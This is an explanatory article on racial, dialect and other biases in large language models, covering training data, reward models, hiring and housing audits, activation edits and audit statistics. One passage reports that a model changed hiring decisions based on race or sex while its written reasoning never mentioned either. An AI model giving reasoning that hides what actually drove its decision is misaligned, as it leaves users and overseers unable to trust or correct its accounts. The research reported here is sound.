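# Racial bias and other present-day harms of large language models, and their study apart from long-term AI risk

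## What counts as a present-day harm

A present-day harm is one that people suffer now because of existing AI systems or the work of building them. This section concerns large language models, the computer programs that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model learns from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out requests. Researchers have found cases where the models treat people worse because of their race, dialect, accent, religion, sex or language. Other studies find no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction. Building the models can also harm the workers who label training data and people who live beside data centres.

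### How developers build the models, and where people meet them

In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather text from across the internet, filter it and feed it to the model, which repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called "weights", so that similar predictions improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the scale at billions or trillions of examples in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in the style of the original, including insults and stereotypes, because people wrote those too.

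Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then collect people's ratings of its outputs and reward it for producing the kind people prefer. They also discourage offensive replies. Post-training takes less computing than pretraining but a great deal of human labour.

Companies rarely release a model to the public by itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A hospital or a letting agency can rent a model and add its own instructions and documents. When something goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model, in what the organisation built on it, or in how staff use the answers, and testing the model alone doesn't always show which.

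By early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Many more encounter them without choosing to, because an employer, a clinic or a landlord has installed one. In housing, SmarterArticles' *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026), a blog post that draws on local reporting in California, describes an AI agent named Eva that greets prospective renters for the landlord Essex Property Trust. It also describes Zoe, an assistant on the listings site Zumper that answers questions about a flat and its neighbourhood and helps to arrange viewings. Bisaha (2026) reported in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* that landlords now use chatbots to manage their dealings with existing tenants too. The exchanges with prospective renters matter because that is when a person finds out that a flat is available, or gives up on it.

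### Three kinds of harm

In machine learning, "bias" was long a technical term for an error in estimation or a lopsided sample. In a 2017 keynote at the field's main conference, Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, asked instead how machine learning systems affect different groups of people. She divided the effects into two kinds, as did a paper she wrote that year with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Most researchers now use the wording from *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020).

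An **allocational harm** arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A **representational harm** arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford insisted that representational harm counts whether or not anybody loses a job or a loan. It can also lead to allocational harm. Crawford's example was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association is demeaning in itself, and an employer who looks up an applicant may act on it.

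A **quality-of-service harm** arises when a system works less well for one group than for another. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for checking such systems, counts this as a harm even when nobody withholds anything. Blodgett and colleagues had earlier classified differences in performance as representational harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) made them a separate category after a review of 172 articles and frameworks.

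All three kinds concern what a finished system does, so they leave out damage from making it. Shelby and colleagues added two broader kinds, which are harm to relations between people, such as loss of privacy, and harm to whole societies, including environmental damage. They found that all five kinds fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, meaning people who already have less power or get worse treatment because of a trait they share.

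### One chatbot in a letting agency

Suppose a letting agency in a large city installs a chatbot that ranks the people who enquire about a flat, describes neighbourhoods, and answers questions in English and Bengali.

A letting agent might use a chatbot to rank forty enquiries about a one-bedroom flat, then telephone the top five people. Two of the forty have the same income, references and moving date, but one has a name common among the city's Black residents. The chatbot ranks that person seventh and the other fourth, so the person ranked seventh gets no viewing. This is an allocational harm, which Shelby and colleagues divide into opportunity loss and economic loss. The person loses an opportunity, and perhaps also money if the search takes another month at a higher rent.

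Suppose someone asks a chatbot what two districts with the same burglary rate are like. The chatbot describes the mostly white one as quiet and good for families. It describes the mostly Black one as lively and suggests taking care there after dark. This is a representational harm, and it affects residents who have never used the chatbot and aren't looking for a flat.

The descriptions may also change with the person asking. In American housing law, "steering" means guiding people towards different areas according to race or another protected trait. Investigators have traditionally tested for it by sending matched pairs of home-seekers to the same agent. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) cites the first audit of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2024. The audit found racial steering, and GPT-4's default recommendations most closely resembled those it gave for white home-seekers.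 Steering falls into two categories, since it relies on assumptions about who belongs where and also withholds information about homes.

In the last job, the bilingual one, a tenant who asks in English when the deposit is due gets the right date, but another who asks in Bengali gets a wrong one. The example is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues list weaker performance in languages that are rarer in the training data among the known limits of current systems. The wrong date is a quality-of-service harm. If the tenant therefore pays late and the agency gives the flat to somebody else, it becomes an allocational harm too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also describes how the first kind of harm can lead to the second.

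Sorting the cases this way is useful because each fault needs a different check. An agency that compared its shortlists by race would catch the skewed ranking. The comparison would miss faults in the descriptions, which might be identical for every applicant, and the agency would need someone who reads Bengali to check the deposit date. An agency that buys the chatbot from a supplier still has a duty to check it. California's Department of Real Estate has warned that licensed agents remain responsible for information that AI produces, according to SmarterArticles.

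### Papers on "bias" that leave out the victim

Some research papers, like blogs and product pages, leave out such details. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in software that handles written language, all they could find up to May 2020, and compared the authors' concerns with what they measured. In 16% of the papers, the motivation was vague or absent. Another problem, found in 32%, was the lack of any apparent moral concern, often with a focus on the system's accuracy instead. Thirty papers stated allocational harm as one of their motives, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some authors named a stereotype in the software and a distant consequence, usually in CV screening, without testing whether that consequence occurred.

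"Racial bias" covers quite different things. In one paper, names common among Black Americans were closer to unpleasant words in a program's internal map of language. In another, software that scores emotion gave different scores to sentences containing those names. Other papers showed that filters for abusive language rated tweets as more offensive when they had features of African American English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, which has its own regular grammar. The first two findings concern how software handles text about Black people, while the filters affect text written by them. The people harmed by the filters are easier to identify, because they are the writers whose posts disappear or who have to change how they write to keep their posts up.

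Blodgett and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state what behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to learn from the people affected. They also wanted representational harm to count in its own right, without reference to the imaginary CV filter. Their percentages describe an older field, since only 17 of the 146 papers dealt with models that generate text or dialogue, while 54 dealt with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a program. Their request still applies, and Fairlearn's guide goes further by avoiding the word "bias" for what its toolkit does and defining unfairness by its impact on people, whatever the cause or intent.

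### From a skewed output to a harmed person

Much of the confusion comes from treating a statistical difference in outputs, an unfair decision and harm to a person as the same thing. Any one of these can occur at the letting agency without the others.

Suppose the agency counts a year of shortlists and finds that they included 30 of every 100 white applicants and 24 of every 100 Black applicants. The statistical difference between the two rates, called the demographic parity difference, is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, or six percentage points. The ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. Under a common rule of thumb, the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's, so the agency just passes.

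The arithmetic doesn't show why the gap exists. The chatbot may mark down applicants with certain names. Or perhaps 30% of the white applicants and 24% of the Black applicants meet the agency's income requirement, and the chatbot shortlisted exactly those people. In that case it satisfies another standard measure, equal opportunity, which compares only the applicants who qualify, even though the overall rates differ. According to Fairlearn, mathematics can't resolve this kind of conflict, because the measures reflect different ideas of fairness.

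So calling the shortlist unfair requires a moral argument about both the income rule and the chatbot. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between wronging and harming people. To wrong people is to treat them unjustly, in a way that is morally indefensible. To harm them is to set back their interests, leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In one of the paper's examples, a company's hiring algorithm rejects a qualified job seeker for belonging to a protected group, but the job seeker never wanted to work there and happily accepts an offer elsewhere. The job seeker has been wronged but perhaps not harmed. In another example, an automated system justifiably picks an employee for redundancy, which harms the employee without wronging them.

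The skewed ranking harms applicants only if it affects what the agent does. If the agent telephones all forty people, nobody loses a viewing. If the agent telephones only five, then under Feinberg's test, whether the applicant in seventh place was harmed depends on whether they would have done better under a fair ranking. Often nobody can know, since one of the others might have taken the flat anyway. This doubt shrinks as the number of lettings grows. If names alone lower applicants' rankings, and agents follow those rankings through thousands of lettings, some people have missed viewings, though nobody can say who. Complaints won't identify them either, because each applicant sees only that their enquiry went unanswered.

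Representational harm follows more directly from a model's output, but the sources disagree about what counts as harm. Feinberg classed many unpleasant experiences as "hurts" and "offenses", which become harms only when they impede an interest. On that view, an insulting description of a district might not be a harm. Blodgett and colleagues would answer that beliefs about how a group speaks or lives help keep the group in a subordinate position, and they point to speakers of African American English who face penalties in schools, in courts and when looking for housing. Their argument seems strong for a description that thousands of house-hunters read, but weaker for a rude sentence that one person sees and ignores.

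*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 papers on the ethics of AI systems and describes them in terms from safety engineering. A measure quantifies a property of a system, and a criterion marks the safe range for that property. A value outside the range signals a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion. Nobody had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users then experienced. The search for papers ended in February 2024, so the review is of little use for judging the newest work on language models. Its findings do suggest that a test of outputs is evidence of a hazard, and that this evidence is better the more closely the test resembles what the letting agent does with the ranking. Engineers act on hazards before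 anyone gets hurt, and a letting agency could reasonably do the same.

### Long-term AI risk

Writers often contrast present-day harms with "long-term AI risk", the danger that much more capable AI escapes human control or causes some other catastrophe. The case that most worries researchers is an AI system that rivals humanity in power and pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. Because this could lead to human extinction, it is called an "existential risk". The labels "present-day" and "long-term" are both simplifications. A biased system may do damage for decades, and *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) objected to "long-term" because many estimates of when such powerful AI will arrive had shrunk from decades to less than ten years. Still, the division shapes who studies what. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered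 bias, but the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, including loss of control, and no longer covered bias.

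## How prejudice gets into a model and what removes it

A language model's weights start as random numbers, so any prejudice in its answers must come from how people build or use it. Developers collect text, train the model to predict that text, adjust the model using people's ratings, and pass it to organisations that write their own instructions. Bias can enter at each of these steps, and a fix that works at one may do little at another.

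### Collecting the text

Most of the open text collections used for pretraining rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that even such a huge archive doesn't represent everybody. Gebru summarised the argument in an interview with The Markup, *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She said that some people have better access to the internet and write more of what is on it, so a model trained on the whole web picks up the views of dominant groups. The model also lags behind social movements such as Black Lives Matter, she said, because its training text is older than they are.

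Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined one such collection in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, holds 365 million documents from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India has tens of millions of English speakers but had only about three pages for every 100 American ones. Nigeria had about three for every 10,000 American pages. A server's location is only a rough guide to the author's, since many sites rent space abroad.

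Dodge and colleagues also examined what the cleaning had removed. The makers of C4 had deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally created to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions decent. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, built from 60 million tweets and American census data. The word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. Much of the deleted text was harmless. Only 31% of a sample of deleted documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters concerned medicine, law and politics.

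Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended the check to 12 open collections, using samples of the four largest. They ran the same classifier and counted the documents for which African American English was the most likely label. Their share ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in its successor, RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering. FineWeb-Edu had 0.0009% (nine documents in a million) and served as a baseline of educational text.

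The true shares may be lower still. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 documents that the classifier had flagged. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the wrongly flagged documents were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The figures are good evidence that the dialect is rare in these collections, but the exact shares are unreliable, because the classifier may also have missed genuine examples.

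The text left after filtering is often a poor sample of how people speak. Among documents in the filtered version of C4 that had features of the dialect, the readers judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the flagged documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to everyday speech.

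Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but they have a similar fault. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Dropping the word list raises the dialect's share of C4 only from 0.07% to 0.11%. It also lets back in many texts that the native speakers considered offensive or stereotyped. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online. They recommend that speakers of the dialect help choose the text.

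The claim that size doesn't guarantee diversity has held up well. In the study, African American English makes up about 0.03% of both OpenWebText, which has 8 million documents, and FineWeb, which has 48.6 billion. The 2021 paper recommended selecting and documenting text carefully instead of taking everything on the web, but careful selection doesn't guarantee diversity either. FineWeb-Edu is among the most strictly selected collections and has the least African American English of all, because its makers were selecting for something else. The lag behind social change matters less for a chatbot that can search the web, though searching doesn't change the associations in its weights.

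### Pretraining

Software cuts the collected text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a passage of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, developers adjust the model's weights to lower a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)]

Each P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. A low loss means the model gave the real text a high probability, whether or not that text is true or fair.

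Suppose the training text includes 100 sentences about Northside, a mostly white district, and 100 about Southside, a mostly Black one with the same burglary rate. Writers call Northside "rough" in 10 sentences and Southside "rough" in 30, and use "quiet" in the rest. A model that gave "rough" a probability of 20% for both districts would have an average loss of 0.500 on that word. A model that gave 10% for Northside and 30% for Southside would have a loss of 0.468. Training pushes the weights towards the unequal probabilities because they predict the writers' words better.

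The way a chatbot chooses its words can exaggerate a prejudice in its training text. If writers called Northside rough 40% of the time and Southside rough 60% of the time, a chatbot that always picked the more likely word would always call Southside rough and never call Northside rough.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in more than 780 copies of models that developers had saved at different points in training. They gave each copy pairs of sentences, such as one that called Italians lazy and one that called them diligent. The bias score was the percentage of pairs in which the copy gave the stereotype a higher probability, so 50% means no preference. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model, the score rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly level.

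They also measured how often the words in each stereotype occurred together in the training text, compared with what chance would predict. At the start of training, when the weights were random, this had no relation to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the model more strongly preferred stereotypes that had stronger support in the text. This is a correlation, but the timing makes it persuasive. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

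If a model learns stereotypes from its training text, training it on a different mix of text might reduce them. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the sentiment words near "Jewish" in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7% of those near "Arab". A question-answering model trained partly on C4 showed the same bias. The gap disappeared in the articles from Al Jazeera, which was encouraging, but Dodge and colleagues warned that it would be very hard to correct many biases at once by choosing websites.

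Yahia and colleagues' results support the warning. They compared 25 models that differed only in the recipe for their training text. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both of the tests used, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality score raised stereotyping by 3.7 percentage points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 points in another. Even these differences may be partly due to chance. When the researchers compared ten smaller models trained on identical text from different random starting points, overall scores on the same test varied by 3.94 points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. Rebalancing is still a reasonable idea, because none of the 25 recipes was designed to balance social groups and a purpose-built collection might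 do better, but there is little evidence for it so far.

Dialect causes a problem in pretraining that is separate from what the model learns about people. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared passages in African American English with the same passages in Standard American English. The software that splits text into tokens used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for African American English, because it breaks spellings such as "buildin'" into several pieces. Some researchers had blamed this splitting for the models' worse performance on the dialect. Yang tested the idea by feeding nine models single characters instead, and the gap in accuracy between the dialects widened in five and narrowed in four. So changing how an already trained model splits text isn't much of a remedy.

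Yang then calculated how each passage would change a model's weights if the model trained on it. The changes from two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, were less similar than the changes from two unrelated documents in Standard American English. This suggests that what a model learns in one dialect carries over poorly to the other.

### Post-training

Post-training can give a model the habits and blind spots of the people who rate answers. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score answers. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the prediction is 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers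 score higher. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains on the choices themselves, so it can pass on the same habits and blind spots.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 scoring models of both kinds. The researchers took 1,843 requests for which the better answer was already known, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the requests and answers into African American English. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When one request asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model correctly scored the refusal higher in the standard version, but scored the answer that revealed the number higher in the dialect version.

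All 17 models also scored the standard versions of the answers higher, even when the request itself was in dialect. This finding is less secure than the fall in accuracy, because rules can produce clumsy sentences, which a reward model might mark down for that reason alone. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, six models scored the standard version significantly higher and nine scored the dialect version significantly higher. Yang's newer test also had mixed results. Reward models scored words found only in African American English higher than their standard counterparts when the words stood alone, but the penalties for whole passages of reasoning varied with the task and the model. These results suggest that reward models handle the dialect unreliably, but not that they always mark it down.

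A reward model that favours replies in standard English may not harm anyone. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that didn't. Misunderstanding the dialect is a clearer fault than not writing in it. Mire and colleagues want speakers to have a say in how models treat their dialect, but they didn't test whether this would improve the scores.

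Developers also use post-training to reduce prejudice, by rewarding polite answers and penalising offensive ones. This can leave indirect associations in place because raters judge only the text in front of them. They give low scores to answers that insult Black people, which makes the model less likely to produce such answers. But they have no reason to object to an answer that politely ranks one tenant below another, unless they also see the ranking with the names swapped. In later experiments on dialect, models that praised Black people when asked directly still judged speakers of African American English harshly.

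Yahia and colleagues looked inside three small models for the stereotyped associations left after post-training. They added random noise to the internal representation of the word that named a social group, which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored the original representation at a single point and measured how much of the preference returned. Representations copied from the model before post-training restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own. Post-training had slightly reduced the preference for racial stereotypes in all three models, but it had strengthened the preference for stereotypes about professions in two and weakened it in one.

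Post-training had a much larger effect on decisions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of CVs that stated each candidate's race, sex and disability status. The post-trained models chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates and women 13% more often than men, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten comparisons of a model before and after post-training, the advantage for Black candidates grew by 413%, the advantage for women by 396% and the penalty for disabled people by 152%.

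Before post-training, the models gave almost no weight to qualifications either. A recruiter who picks CVs nearly at random will show little bias of any kind, so the models' low bias at that stage doesn't show that they were fair. Post-training also increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Part of the change in bias that Wang and colleagues measured therefore reflects models starting to respond to what the CVs contain, including details that should have made no difference.

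Disability may have fared worse because of the training examples. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, and found that examples arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 40% less common than examples arguing for the equal standing of racial groups. This difference is consistent with the worse result for disability, but it does not prove that the training examples caused it.

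Bender and colleagues were right in 2021 that web text carries the prejudices of those who write it, and Yahia and colleagues show that prejudiced associations survive post-training. But a model's decisions don't always follow those prejudices. The models that Wang and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black candidates even before post-training, and favoured them about five times as strongly after it.

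### Instructions and context

Even when an organisation rents a model that is already trained, the wording of a request can change the result. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two open models complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. When the user claimed to be a Black man, the models refused more often and their answers were less like the original text. When the instruction was in African American English instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the original, but their tone was more negative. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models react too strongly to explicit keywords. They wrote the dialect with a language model's help and used it in only one sentence of each request, so the result may not hold for people who speak the dialect.

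The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair, and this works in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs under names that suggested different races and sexes, and asked whether to interview each candidate. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the request contained little other information, the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below 2% in all four open models tested.

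Then they made the request more like a real employer's by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences of up to 12% appeared despite the instructions, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In Mistral Small, one of the open models, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2% to 11%.

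The effect was hard to predict. Given the description of Meta, three leading commercial models of the time showed gaps of 6% to 9%. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting it changed little.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the indication of the candidate's race or sex changed, and its reasoning included no mention of either. Removing names wouldn't be enough to prevent bias. When Karvonen and Marks made CVs anonymous but added an alumni group from a historically Black college or a mostly white one, the models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. This result is also evidence against the view that safety training affects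 only explicit mentions of race.

An employer that tests its fairness instruction on a few CVs with no other context could easily conclude, wrongly, that the instruction has removed the bias. A letting agency could make the same mistake if it tested its chatbot without the landlord's rules and building description that the chatbot will be given in use.

### Editing the model from the inside

As a model reads a request, it represents each token at each stage of processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks changed these numbers directly. They ran a model on simple invented cases and averaged its activations for each group, for example for cases about white people and cases about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some scaling, gives a direction, which can be thought of as a line with one group towards each end. They then moved every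 activation to the midpoint of that line:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the groups. If the white average were 4 and the Black average were 2, the midpoint would be 3. Activations at 4.2 and 1.7 would both move to 3, and everything unrelated to that direction would stay the same. The researchers did this for race and sex, at every token and every layer of the model.

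In the four open models, the edit usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%. It also worked when the college was the only clue to race. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Reassuringly, directions taken from invented cases worked on real CVs. But Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two sexes, and their requests usually had no detailed job description.

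An edit can change a model's answers while leaving the information inside the model, which might still use it when responding to another request. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports tests on Llama 2, an older open model. A common kind of edit, which adds a fixed amount along a direction, made the model favour words of the opposite gender in 92.6% of cases. But a separate classifier could still recover the original gender from the edited activations 99.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. The paper's own method brought this down to 63.3%, but the activations then held less information about people's professions. Karvonen and Marks used a different edit, so these figures don't apply to it directly.

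Editing has also done well against dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) covers six models that tended to continue text in Standard American English even when it began in dialect. The researchers took a direction from 7,000 pairs of sentences and added it at the four layers that mattered most. This largely preserved the models' fluency in standard English and moved them towards matching the writer's dialect about twice as far as the best of three alternatives (instructions, a method that gives more weight to the preceding text, and a light form of retraining). Among earlier remedies, training on more dialect can make a model worse at standard English, and translating a user's words before the model sees them removes the dialect. A stronger push towards dialect won't suit everyone, however, since some Black users want to choose when a model writes that way.

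These remedies are hard to rank because most studies use their own tests. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for eight methods, four that change the request and four that retrain the model. On present evidence, editing is the most dependable way to reduce a known bias in a specific decision. But it requires access to the model's activations, which a letting agency using a commercial chatbot doesn't have. The agency can rewrite the chatbot's instructions and test them on realistic enquiries, but it has to rely on the supplier for anything else.

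## How audits measure bias and how they mislead

Researchers usually test whether a model treats people differently because of race by running a paired audit. They give the model two cases that are identical except for a sign of race, and compare the answers. Economists developed the method by sending matched fictitious résumés to real employers. It suits language models because a researcher can give a model thousands of cases and repeat any of them. But small choices in the audit's design can change its result.

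### Running a paired audit

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the usual steps in an audit of fourteen models. They wrote a candidate profile for a real job advert, including education and past jobs. They made two copies of the profile and gave one a name distinctive of white Americans and the other a name distinctive of Black Americans. The model saw each copy separately, always with the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. They repeated this for 24,024 pairs. Because only the names differ within a pair, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the names.

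Suppose a letting agency tests its chatbot for racial bias. (The numbers here are invented.) The agency writes 1,000 enquiries, sends each under both a white-sounding and a Black-sounding name, and asks the chatbot whether to offer a viewing. The chatbot answers yes to both versions of 250 enquiries and no to both versions of 690. For the other 60, it offers a viewing only to the white-sounding name in 40 cases and only to the Black-sounding name in 20.

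The white names therefore get viewings 29% of the time and the Black names 27%, a gap of 2 percentage points. In hiring, where "yes" means an interview, this difference is known as the callback gap. Pairs with matching answers add equally to both rates, so only the others affect the gap:

gap = 100 × (b − c) / n = 100 × (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white name got a yes, c is the number in which only the Black name did, and n is the total number of pairs.

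McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily have produced the gap. If names made no difference, each of the 60 differing pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 60 = 361 / 60 ≈ 6.0

Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more cautious. If names made no difference, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 6.0 about 1.4% of the time, so the agency has fairly good evidence that names matter. If the 60 pairs had split 31 to 29, the gap would have been 0.2 points and the test statistic about 0.02.

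### When the same question gets two answers

Many audits report a simpler figure, the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer changed when the sign of race changed. In the letting example it is 6%, or 60 enquiries. The names did not necessarily cause all 60 changes, because a chatbot may also change its answer when someone asks the same question again. The rate at which this happens is called the noise floor.

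The noise arises mainly because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a chatbot says yes to an enquiry with probability p, two identical enquiries will get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). For an enquiry that gets a yes 90% of the time, this probability is 18%.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor in medical decisions. They wrote descriptions of sixteen invented patients and ran each one, unchanged, ten times through a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. Two runs of the same description produced different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about prescribing controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor maker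 explained the differences.

In a small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Repeating the original description word for word changed 5. Without the repeat, an auditor might have reported that a quarter of the decisions depended on who the patient was. An accidental rewording of one instruction affected both counts, and the pilot's four patients are too few to show anything about race.

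A flip rate close to the noise floor doesn't show that a model is fair, either. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected flip rate = average noise floor for the two groups + (difference in their chances of a yes)²

Suppose a borderline enquiry gets a viewing 60% of the time under a white name and 50% under a Black one. Two runs with the same name would give different results 48% of the time for the white name and 50% for the Black one, so the average noise floor is 49%. Swapping the names raises the flip rate only to 50%, because the ten-point gap adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An auditor looking only at flips would probably miss a serious bias.

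McNemar's test deals with this better because it uses the direction of each change. Random changes should favour each group equally often, so a split of 40 to 20 is evidence of bias even if the chatbot's noise floor is 6%. The test can still miss a chatbot that favours white names for some flats and Black names for others, since the two effects cancel out.

Auditors can reduce the noise by setting the model's "temperature", the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. This removed all inconsistency between repeated runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model they accessed through a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. If the letting agency's chatbot normally runs at a higher temperature, an audit at zero doesn't test the version that applicants use. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend repeating each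 case for both groups at the settings in use, and publishing the noise floor next to the flip rate.

The noise floor also has to be measured in the same way as the disparity it is compared with. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe a mistake in their own earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores with the gap between two repeat runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and taken it for a substantial disparity. Six random numbers are usually more spread out than two, so normally distributed noise alone would give a ratio of about 2.25.

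### Names, dialects and labels

An auditor also has to decide how to signal race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice matters, using 14.8 million prompts and three models. The prompts asked whether to seek medical care for a symptom, what salary to request, or whether some treatment was illegal. None of the correct answers depended on race. The researchers signalled race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with someone from the group, or a translation of the question into African American English.

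In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signs of race gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other white users. Tonneau and colleagues then took the direction that most signs agreed on as the reference. An audit that used only one sign would have reached a different conclusion 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. Disagreement with the majority isn't quite the same as error, because the majority could be wrong and some of the gaps were tiny. The eight reversals are stronger evidence because the margins of error didn't overlap.

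One reason for the conflict is that models often fail to connect a cue, such as a name, with a racial group. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label. It identified them 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. An audit that uses names may therefore find no bias partly because the model often didn't link the names to a race.

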